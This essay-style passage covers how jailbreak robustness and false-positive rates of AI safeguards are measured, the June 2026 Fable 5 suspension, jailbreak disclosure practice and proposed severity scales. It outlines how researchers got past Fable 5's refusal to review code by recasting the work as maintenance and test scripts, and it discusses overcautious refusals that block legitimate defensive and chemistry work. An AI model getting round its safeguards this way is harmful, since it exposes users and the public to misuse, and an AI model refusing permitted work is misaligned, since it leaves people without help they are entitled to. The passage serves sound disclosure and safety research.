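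The success rate also depends heavily on who is counted. Anthropic counted 339 participants in the public demonstration, but 13,960 people tried it. The smaller figure includes only those who passed the first question. Four people passed every level, which is about 1 in 85 of the smaller group and 1 in 3,490 of everyone who tried. Many people in the larger group probably tried a prompt or two out of curiosity, so the smaller group is a better guide to what determined attackers can do.

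A researcher with a null result should report the number of people who tried, their experience, the hours each spent, the feedback they received and the best partial success. "Three experts each tried for 40 hours, and the best technique answered four of ten questions" is more informative than a bound calculated from thousands of attempts.

### False positives

A system that blocks every request is impossible to jailbreak but useless, so any measure of robustness needs to be paired with a measure of wrongly blocked requests. Anthropic reports that its first improved classifiers raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, while the production version of their successor refused 0.05 percent of traffic, which it calls an 87 percent drop.

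The first figure came from a random sample of 5,000 conversations, so the increase was only about 19 conversations and wasn't statistically significant. The second came from a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. In the newer paper's own comparison, the older design refused 0.073 percent of traffic, which would make the drop a little under a third. The two intermediate versions refused less than the final one, at 0.038 and 0.036 percent.

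Anthropic also describes the 0.05 percent as refusals of "harmless queries", but the paper counts all production queries that the classifiers flagged, some of which may have been real attacks. False positives can't exceed 0.05 percent of traffic, but we can't tell from that figure how often a flag is wrong. Suppose a million requests produce 500 flags, and 50 of those flagged requests are dangerous. The classifiers then wrongly block only 0.045 percent of traffic, but nine out of ten flags are on harmless requests. This matters if the provider uses flags to decide whom to ban.

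An average over all traffic can also hide a serious problem for a small group. Anthropic's first classifiers increased refusals more noticeably on chemistry questions. The activation check in the newer system, tested by itself, flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. Most people never ask Claude about laboratory chemistry, so a chemist could be blocked every week with little effect on the overall rate.

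A test of harmless requests should include difficult ones from the same field as the attacks, as OpenAI's does for biology. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the share of severe biology requests that the model handled safely rose from 94.3 to 99.8 percent, while unnecessary refusals of harmless biology requests doubled from 1.1 to 2.2 percent. That trade may be worthwhile, but reporting only the first result would leave out the increase in unnecessary refusals.

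OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna refused 87.5 percent of cybersecurity jailbreak prompts, while the larger GPT-6 Sol refused 79.8 percent. OpenAI cautions that some of Luna's high scores may reflect a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones.

### OpenAI's recent figures and the safeguards behind them

OpenAI's reports on GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 contain results for several different configurations.

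| Result | Safeguards in the test |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% of high-risk biology jailbreak prompts, and GPT-6 Astra refused 97.3% | The models' trained refusals only |
| GPT-5.6's monitoring caught 94.8% of high-risk biology examples and 80.6% of cybersecurity ones | The monitoring system, scored separately from the model's refusals |
| Astra refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio had marked for refusal, against 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol | A configuration with safeguards |
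| Four private red teams found no jailbreak in Astra that met OpenAI's criteria | The safeguards, with feedback to testers on what each stage blocked |
| UK AISI found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 in every round | The safeguards, with extra information for testers |

These prompts, like the cybersecurity set, targeted OpenAI's earlier models, so GPT-5.6 Sol's 5.8 percent is not as bad as it looks. Astra's score is better evidence of progress than the comparison with Sol suggests, because half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used to create training data. Its 95 percent confidence interval, 95.6 to 98.7 percent, accounts for chance in the selection of prompts but not for new kinds of attack.

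Only a test of GPT-5.6 Sol's refusals and monitoring together can give their combined failure rate. The first two rows show that refusals miss 94.2 percent of biology jailbreaks and monitoring misses 5.2 percent of dangerous content. Multiplying these figures gives about 4.9 percent, which isn't a reliable estimate because they come from different sets of examples and the two layers may fail on the same requests.

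Headlines often omit these details. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI cites an improvement from 59 to 91.5 percent on cybersecurity jailbreaks without mentioning that the production classifiers were off, which the system card disclosed two days later. A reader of the first document alone could easily conclude that one in twelve such attacks would get past the finished product, but the test didn't measure the finished product.

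The private red teams found no qualifying jailbreak in Astra, but OpenAI's own automated search did find new jailbreaks that got help with developing exploits. OpenAI then added protections against them. Old cybersecurity jailbreaks and systematic variations on known attacks produced no successful exploits on OpenAI's benchmark. Testers who searched for new methods with access to the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies had more success.

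## Reporting a jailbreak and judging its severity

Suppose a doctoral student finds one technique that gets a chatbot to answer eight of the ten prohibited requests in a study plan. The student now has a working attack on a public product and a folder of dangerous answers, and wants the company to fix the flaw before anyone else uses it. The work from here runs roughly in this order:

1. Stop collecting harmful answers. Once the technique has been through the planned list, more answers add little evidence, and any of them could leak.
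2. Preserve the evidence. The full log belongs in encrypted storage that only named people can open, and working copies should leave out the dangerous details.
3. Report the technique privately to the developer, and to any other developer whose model it also defeats.
4. Agree with the developer on how severe it is, and get the reasons in writing.
5. Retest after the repair, using the original technique, close variations and harmless requests.
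6. Decide what to publish and when.

The researcher should also report whether an older or weaker model gives the same help without a jailbreak. That question was central to a dispute over severity that kept Claude Fable 5 offline for nearly three weeks in June 2026.

### Finding someone to report to

In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper manages research at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many developers before release. To report a jailbreak that concerns weapons of mass destruction to either company, researchers must join a bounty program and sign an NDA. Anthropic's program for Fable 5 cyber jailbreaks pays nothing, but it accepts reports from anyone and doesn't require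 an NDA.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the feedback tools that Google offers instead. They found that users can mark an answer as unsafe, but can't describe the technique that produced it and get no acknowledgement.

In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to the safety address of xAI (now SpaceXAI). He included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. The company may have acted on the report without telling him, and one case doesn't show how it handles other reports. But a researcher who hears nothing doesn't know whether to wait, retest or warn somebody else.

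Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits explains some of the silence, because a written record of a known flaw could later help a victim prove negligence. That is plausible, but they offer no direct evidence for it in this case, and having too few staff to answer reports would produce the same silence.

If the only contact is a general email address, the first message should give the type of harm and the number of requests answered, then ask for a secure way to send the rest. Researchers can also try FLARE-AI, a free tool that a group from MIT, Stanford and other universities released in July 2026. It passes reports to CERT/CC, which has coordinated repairs to software flaws since 1988. The tool is at an early stage, and AI companies don't have to take part.

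### The Fable 5 suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. On the same day, it gave Mythos 5 to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Mythos 5 has the same underlying model as Fable 5 but fewer safeguards.

Amazon's researchers tested both models, along with a version of Claude Opus. Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* gives the fullest outside description of their paper. Its author, Katie Moussouris, founded the company, created Microsoft's first bug bounty and co-wrote the international standards for disclosing software flaws. According to Moussouris, the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems. The researchers then asked for help with ordinary maintenance and, through several manual steps, turned the output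 into scripts that tested the repairs.

Anthropic describes the result a little differently, saying that Fable 5 identified a number of vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. Both descriptions could fit the same code, because testing a repair may require attempting the attack it should stop.

Amazon reportedly told Anthropic about the issue first. According to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also discussed it with US officials, though reportedly as part of a broader concern about what the most advanced models can do.

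#### The government's account

The administration said that a "highly credible trusted partner" had reported a jailbreak. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), reports that the Commerce Department acted when Anthropic didn't immediately fix the flaw and disable access. CNAS adds that researchers at several other companies had reportedly jailbroken the model too.

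On June 12, the department barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they lived. Tom's Hardware reported that the order covered even Anthropic's non-citizen staff. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to CNAS, the US had never before used export controls to restrict an AI model.

The order came three days after the public release, far short of the usual 90 days for fixing a flaw. A government can reasonably move faster if it thinks people are in danger. But although the credibility of the person reporting a jailbreak is a reason to investigate, it doesn't show how dangerous the technique is.

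Anthropic complied but objected that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". It argued that applying the same standard to every company would halt new releases. The argument is sound, though Anthropic had a great deal of money at stake. Nobody has built a model that resists all jailbreaks, so a rule that withdrew any model with a narrow jailbreak would leave very few on the market.

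The order also came amid a political dispute. The Pentagon had already named Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and officials had clashed with the company over surveillance and autonomous weapons. CyberScoop quoted Senator Mark Warner asking whether "objective national security concerns or something else" lay behind the order. His question is reasonable given this history, but the history doesn't establish the motive.

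#### Moussouris's criticism

Anthropic gave Moussouris the Amazon paper privately and asked for an opinion. Moussouris concluded that the prompts worked because they were legitimate defensive requests. Programmers need a model to repair a file, explain why the repair matters and write a test to confirm it. On this view, a company can't remove this ability without making the model worse at repairing software, and attackers can turn to foreign and open-weight models that US export controls don't reach.

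Dozens of security experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Moussouris acknowledged that the colleagues who agreed hadn't read the paper, so their signatures are evidence of the profession's opinion of the controls but not of the jailbreak's severity. Moussouris's own reading of the paper is better evidence of severity, although Anthropic chose who got to see it.

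#### What weaker models could do

Anthropic found that weaker models, both its own and other companies', could match Fable 5 on these tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, could also identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report and reproduce the exploit demonstration.

This is strong evidence that the answers in the report gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere, but weaker evidence about the technique itself. If the test code contains only flaws that ordinary models can find, the test can't show whether the technique would also make Fable 5 find flaws that only it can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to its strongest models, and it spent two weeks reviewing the evidence with Amazon and the government. An outside tester could check by running the technique on flaws that all the weaker models had missed.

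### The repair and its cost

The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with the new classifier, which blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases. Anthropic says that when the technique does get through, the answer may not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers, who tested the safeguards from before and after the repair, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the Commerce Department's own testers thought highly even of the safeguards in place when the department restricted the model.

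As Moussouris had predicted, the repair caused more false positives in routine coding. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris argued that the organizations most in need of help would get answers from a weaker model, since most of them would never qualify for Mythos 5. Moussouris also argued that other American developers would feel pressure to avoid export controls of their own by making their filters oversensitive.

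The classifier does stop the reported technique, so Moussouris was too pessimistic in saying that nobody could meaningfully fix the behavior. The complaint about false positives is harder to dismiss. Anthropic itself said the technique had allowed only routine defensive work. The company therefore accepted more false positives to block something it considered low risk. It didn't say how many more, so nobody outside the company can tell whether a typical programmer loses one request a month or several a day.

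### Anthropic's severity scale

Anthropic concluded from the episode that companies and governments needed a common way to describe how severe a jailbreak is. In early July, it published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, or CJS, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares CJS to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws.

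A reviewer scores the jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools or weaker models can do the same | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds experts up, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
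| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential | The technique is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

The sum of the four scores gives one of five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

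The calculated level is a minimum that nobody may lower. A reviewer may raise it if, for example, a narrow technique has exposed a critical flaw in software that millions of people use, or if the developer cannot block the technique soon.

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports two of Anthropic's examples. A publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behavior across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4, while a harmless demonstration of a database attack that appears in common tutorials is rated CJS-0.

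The capability gain from a jailbreak depends on the date. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would be rated above CJS-0. If a model found it today, the rating would be CJS-0, because every scanner already detects the flaw and the model would add nothing. An unrepaired jailbreak can therefore receive a lower severity rating over time as other models gain the same capability.

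#### Scoring the Amazon technique

Based on Anthropic's findings, the Amazon technique is CJS-0. Weaker public models could do everything described in the report, so the capability gain is zero and the other axes don't affect the rating.

If a reviewer decided that the technique unlocked a little more than the weaker models could do, breadth would score above zero because the technique exposed several vulnerabilities. Ease of weaponization would probably be low, since the researchers needed several manual steps. Discoverability would have been zero while the people who knew the technique kept it confidential, then risen to the maximum on June 14, when Moussouris published the requests in a blog post. Fable 5 was offline by then, so nobody could try the requests on it.

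So the total could change by the full value of one axis in an afternoon, even if the model stayed the same. Whether the total mattered at all would depend on the judgment about capability gain.

A cyber jailbreak gets the top score for capability gain only if it produces expert-level work or speeds up experts. Biology would need a different rule, because a jailbreak that taught thousands of novices what every specialist knows could be very dangerous without helping experts.

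### The CNAS alternative

CNAS proposed four axes of its own on June 26, a few days before Anthropic first outlined its scale. They overlap with Anthropic's but aren't the same:

| Question for the reviewer | Anthropic's axis | CNAS's axis |
|---|---|---|
| How much dangerous ability does an attacker gain? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many requests does it work on? | Breadth, within cybersecurity | Universality, within one subject or across several |
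| Does it keep working through a long task? | None | Depth |
| How much effort does an attack take? | Ease of weaponization | None |
| How many people can get hold of it? | Discoverability | Diffusion |

Depth is the most useful addition. According to Fable 5's documentation, which CNAS cites, UK AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and within days extended it to longer tasks in which the model works as an agent. The longer version is more worrying because an agent can carry out many steps of an attack by itself. A reviewer using CNAS's criteria would record that difference directly. A reviewer using Anthropic's would have to count it as a larger capability gain or as less work for the attacker, and two reviewers might choose differently.

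CNAS also distinguishes between a publicly described technique and a prompt that anyone can copy. The distinction matters to authors because an attacker who reads a general explanation of an idea still has to work out how to apply it.

The CNAS proposal recommends stronger responses to higher risks, ranging from a repair to identity checks to withdrawing public access. But it has no points or thresholds, so two officials could agree on all four axes and still disagree about whether to withdraw the model. Anthropic's scale is more usable for that reason, and adding a depth axis to it would be better than choosing between the two.

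Neither set of axes directly measures how many companies' products a technique defeats. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a 0-to-10 score that includes this measure and is used by a bounty program that isn't tied to one developer. The share of vendors affected counts for 25 percent of the score, the share of models for 15 percent, and the range of subjects and the danger of the answers for 30 percent each. A technique that defeats the products of all five tested vendors instead of one gains two points from the vendor term alone. That seems right, because five companies then have to repair their products before anyone can safely publish the details.

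#### The November proposal

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, later proposed its own rating system. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reported on November 10 that the system is styled after the software one and grades jailbreaks on capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely resemble three of Anthropic's axes. Researchers reporting a jailbreak now should ask the developer which framework and version it uses, because "medium" could mean different things under the July draft and the Forum's system.

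### Developers grading their own failures

A developer has an incentive to give a jailbreak of its own product a low severity rating. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that companies like to advertise how well their models withstood outside testing, and a confirmed universal jailbreak undermines that claim. In FAR.AI's experience, companies listen to reports but dispute their severity, decide alone when to fix the problem, and don't guarantee that they will act.

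The two authors don't describe the disputed findings in enough detail for readers to judge who was right. Researchers have an incentive to overstate severity, since a critical flaw brings more attention than a minor one. But the developer decides the severity, so its bias toward understating it has more effect.

Anthropic's rule against lowering a calculated severity level helps only after someone has entered the scores. A developer could still get a low total by testing the technique on easy tasks or by counting an obscure tool as "widely available". A score of zero for capability gain ends the scoring, so a single comparison that understates the gain as zero is enough to make a jailbreak informational. Because the scoring axes are published, a researcher can at least say which score is wrong and ask for the test behind it.

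Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that an independent expert should hear appeals against a published rubric. The company could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval and would have to include the decision in published statistics. A company could adopt this without waiting for a new institution. The expert would have to see the prompts and some of the answers, but companies already share such material with outside red teams.

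Outside graders can also misjudge a jailbreak's severity. If Anthropic's description is accurate, the government restricted Fable 5 based on verbal evidence, before anyone had shown that the technique gave attackers something new. Any grader should first reproduce the attack and try the same tasks on other models, as CNAS recommends.

### When keeping quiet lowers the score

Under Anthropic's draft, a jailbreak scores zero for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. This makes sense as a measure of immediate danger, because the developer has more time to fix the vulnerability if only two people know the technique than if a million have seen it online.

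It makes less sense as a measure of how badly the safeguard failed. Suppose two students separately find the same jailbreak after an hour of casual testing. One reports it privately and the other posts it. The safeguard is equally weak, but the private report could get a lower severity level and a slower fix. That would give the student who reported privately a reason to publish, since doing so would raise the score.

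The draft is also ambiguous about this case. It gives the full score to a technique that is very easy to find and zero to one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, and the students' jailbreak meets both conditions. A developer that chose zero would assume that nobody else will spend an hour on the same idea.

A better rule would be to score how hard the technique is to find independently, and to record separately whether it is public. Until the framework includes such a rule, a researcher can ask the developer for two severity levels, one for now and one for after the technique leaks. The developer should use the second to decide how quickly to fix the problem, since the researcher can't guarantee that the technique will stay secret.

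### Deciding what to publish

Close variations of a jailbreak often still work after a fix, so the exact prompts and harmful answers may need to stay private even after a retest shows that the original jailbreak fails.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose roughly the right limits on NDAs. They would let NDAs cover full prompts and harmful outputs, but allow researchers to describe their work at a high level once the developer has fixed the flaw or a set period has passed. Researchers could also tell governments and any other company whose models the jailbreak works on.

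The bounties for weapons jailbreaks are much stricter about disclosure. Anthropic's terms, for example, bar participants from disclosing even resolved jailbreaks without consent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think such terms do more to protect companies' reputations than the public. Their view is persuasive when the flaw has been repaired and is described without its prompt, but less so for a biological jailbreak whose variations still work. The terms may also stop a researcher from warning another company that the same technique defeats its models, which is hard to defend on safety grounds.

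A useful public report can leave out the technique and still include:

- the model, its version and the dates of the tests
- how many prohibited requests the technique answered, out of how many
- how many attempts and hours it took
- the severity level, who assigned it and any disagreement
- when the developer replied and when it made the repair
- the results of the retest, including harmless requests

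If a technique works on several companies' products, researchers should wait to publish until every company has fixed the flaw, up to a deadline agreed in advance. Otherwise, a paper about the first company's flaw could lead attackers to the same flaw in the other companies' products.

The hardest case is when a company never answers. After waiting a reasonable time and trying a second channel, the researcher could publish the fact that a serious jailbreak exists and the dates of the reports, without describing the method. Some attackers may then start looking for the jailbreak. But if the researcher never published anything, the company could ignore the flaw without consequences, and customers would go on relying on a safeguard that doesn't work.

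### A government office for reports

Anthropic has promised to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks and to share new safeguards for independent testing. It also said it would join a clearinghouse for cybersecurity vulnerabilities that a presidential order of June 2, 2026, called for. These arrangements are between the company and the government, so they don't give independent researchers a place to report jailbreaks.

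The White House launched a federal clearinghouse called Gold Eagle in July. Luta Security says the clearinghouse coordinates scans, checks findings and decides which repairs come first in open-source software and critical infrastructure. That description covers software flaws but doesn't clearly include prompts that get past a chatbot's filters, so a researcher should ask before submitting one.

CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to jointly run a standing process for handling jailbreak reports. Officials would receive each report, reproduce the attack and its variations, test them on other companies' models, judge the severity and coordinate the response. They would also meet developers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders were ahead.

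Such a process would probably have produced a calmer response to the Amazon report, because somebody would have compared Fable 5 with weaker models before the controls instead of after them. But the same officials would also authorize public disclosure, so a researcher who now needs a company's consent to publish might need the government's as well, and the government may also want to avoid embarrassment.

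Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse, which would separate those jobs better. It would grade reports, notify all affected companies and relevant government bodies at once, and help researchers publish after a fixed embargo. Participating companies would pay for the bounties, so the clearinghouse would need protection from its funders.

### Whether the case encourages reporting

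Some of what followed the Amazon report should encourage other researchers. Anthropic fixed the flaw within weeks, published a draft scale and opened a reporting channel with unusually good terms. It also said it was creating a team to watch its main jailbreak reporting channels around the clock.

Amazon is a poor model for an ordinary researcher, though, because its chief executive could speak to US officials, while Barton-Cooper couldn't get a personal reply about a chemical-weapons jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure, more than the severity of the risk, explains why Anthropic has an open channel for cyber jailbreaks and a closed one for those involving weapons of mass destruction. If they are right, researchers may learn to take their findings to officials or the press before the developer has had a fair chance to respond.

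The suspension could also discourage careful people from reporting minor flaws. A researcher who reports a narrow bypass expects a repair, and perhaps an argument about severity. Here, the report led to a worldwide suspension of two models and then to filters that interfered with legitimate programmers' work. Someone who uses Fable 5 for work, or whose laboratory depends on Anthropic's goodwill, might decide that a borderline finding isn't worth reporting. Legal safe harbors don't remove that worry, because it isn't about being sued.

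Developers may have learned to be cautious too. After seeing a rival lose its main product over a disputed report, a company has more reason to fix flaws quickly, but also to call them minor and keep them private.

The case has probably made it easier to report a cyber jailbreak in Fable 5, but has done little for people testing for other harms or testing other companies' models. Anthropic could provide better evidence by publishing how many reports its open channel receives, how quickly it answers them and how often the reporter disputes the grade.
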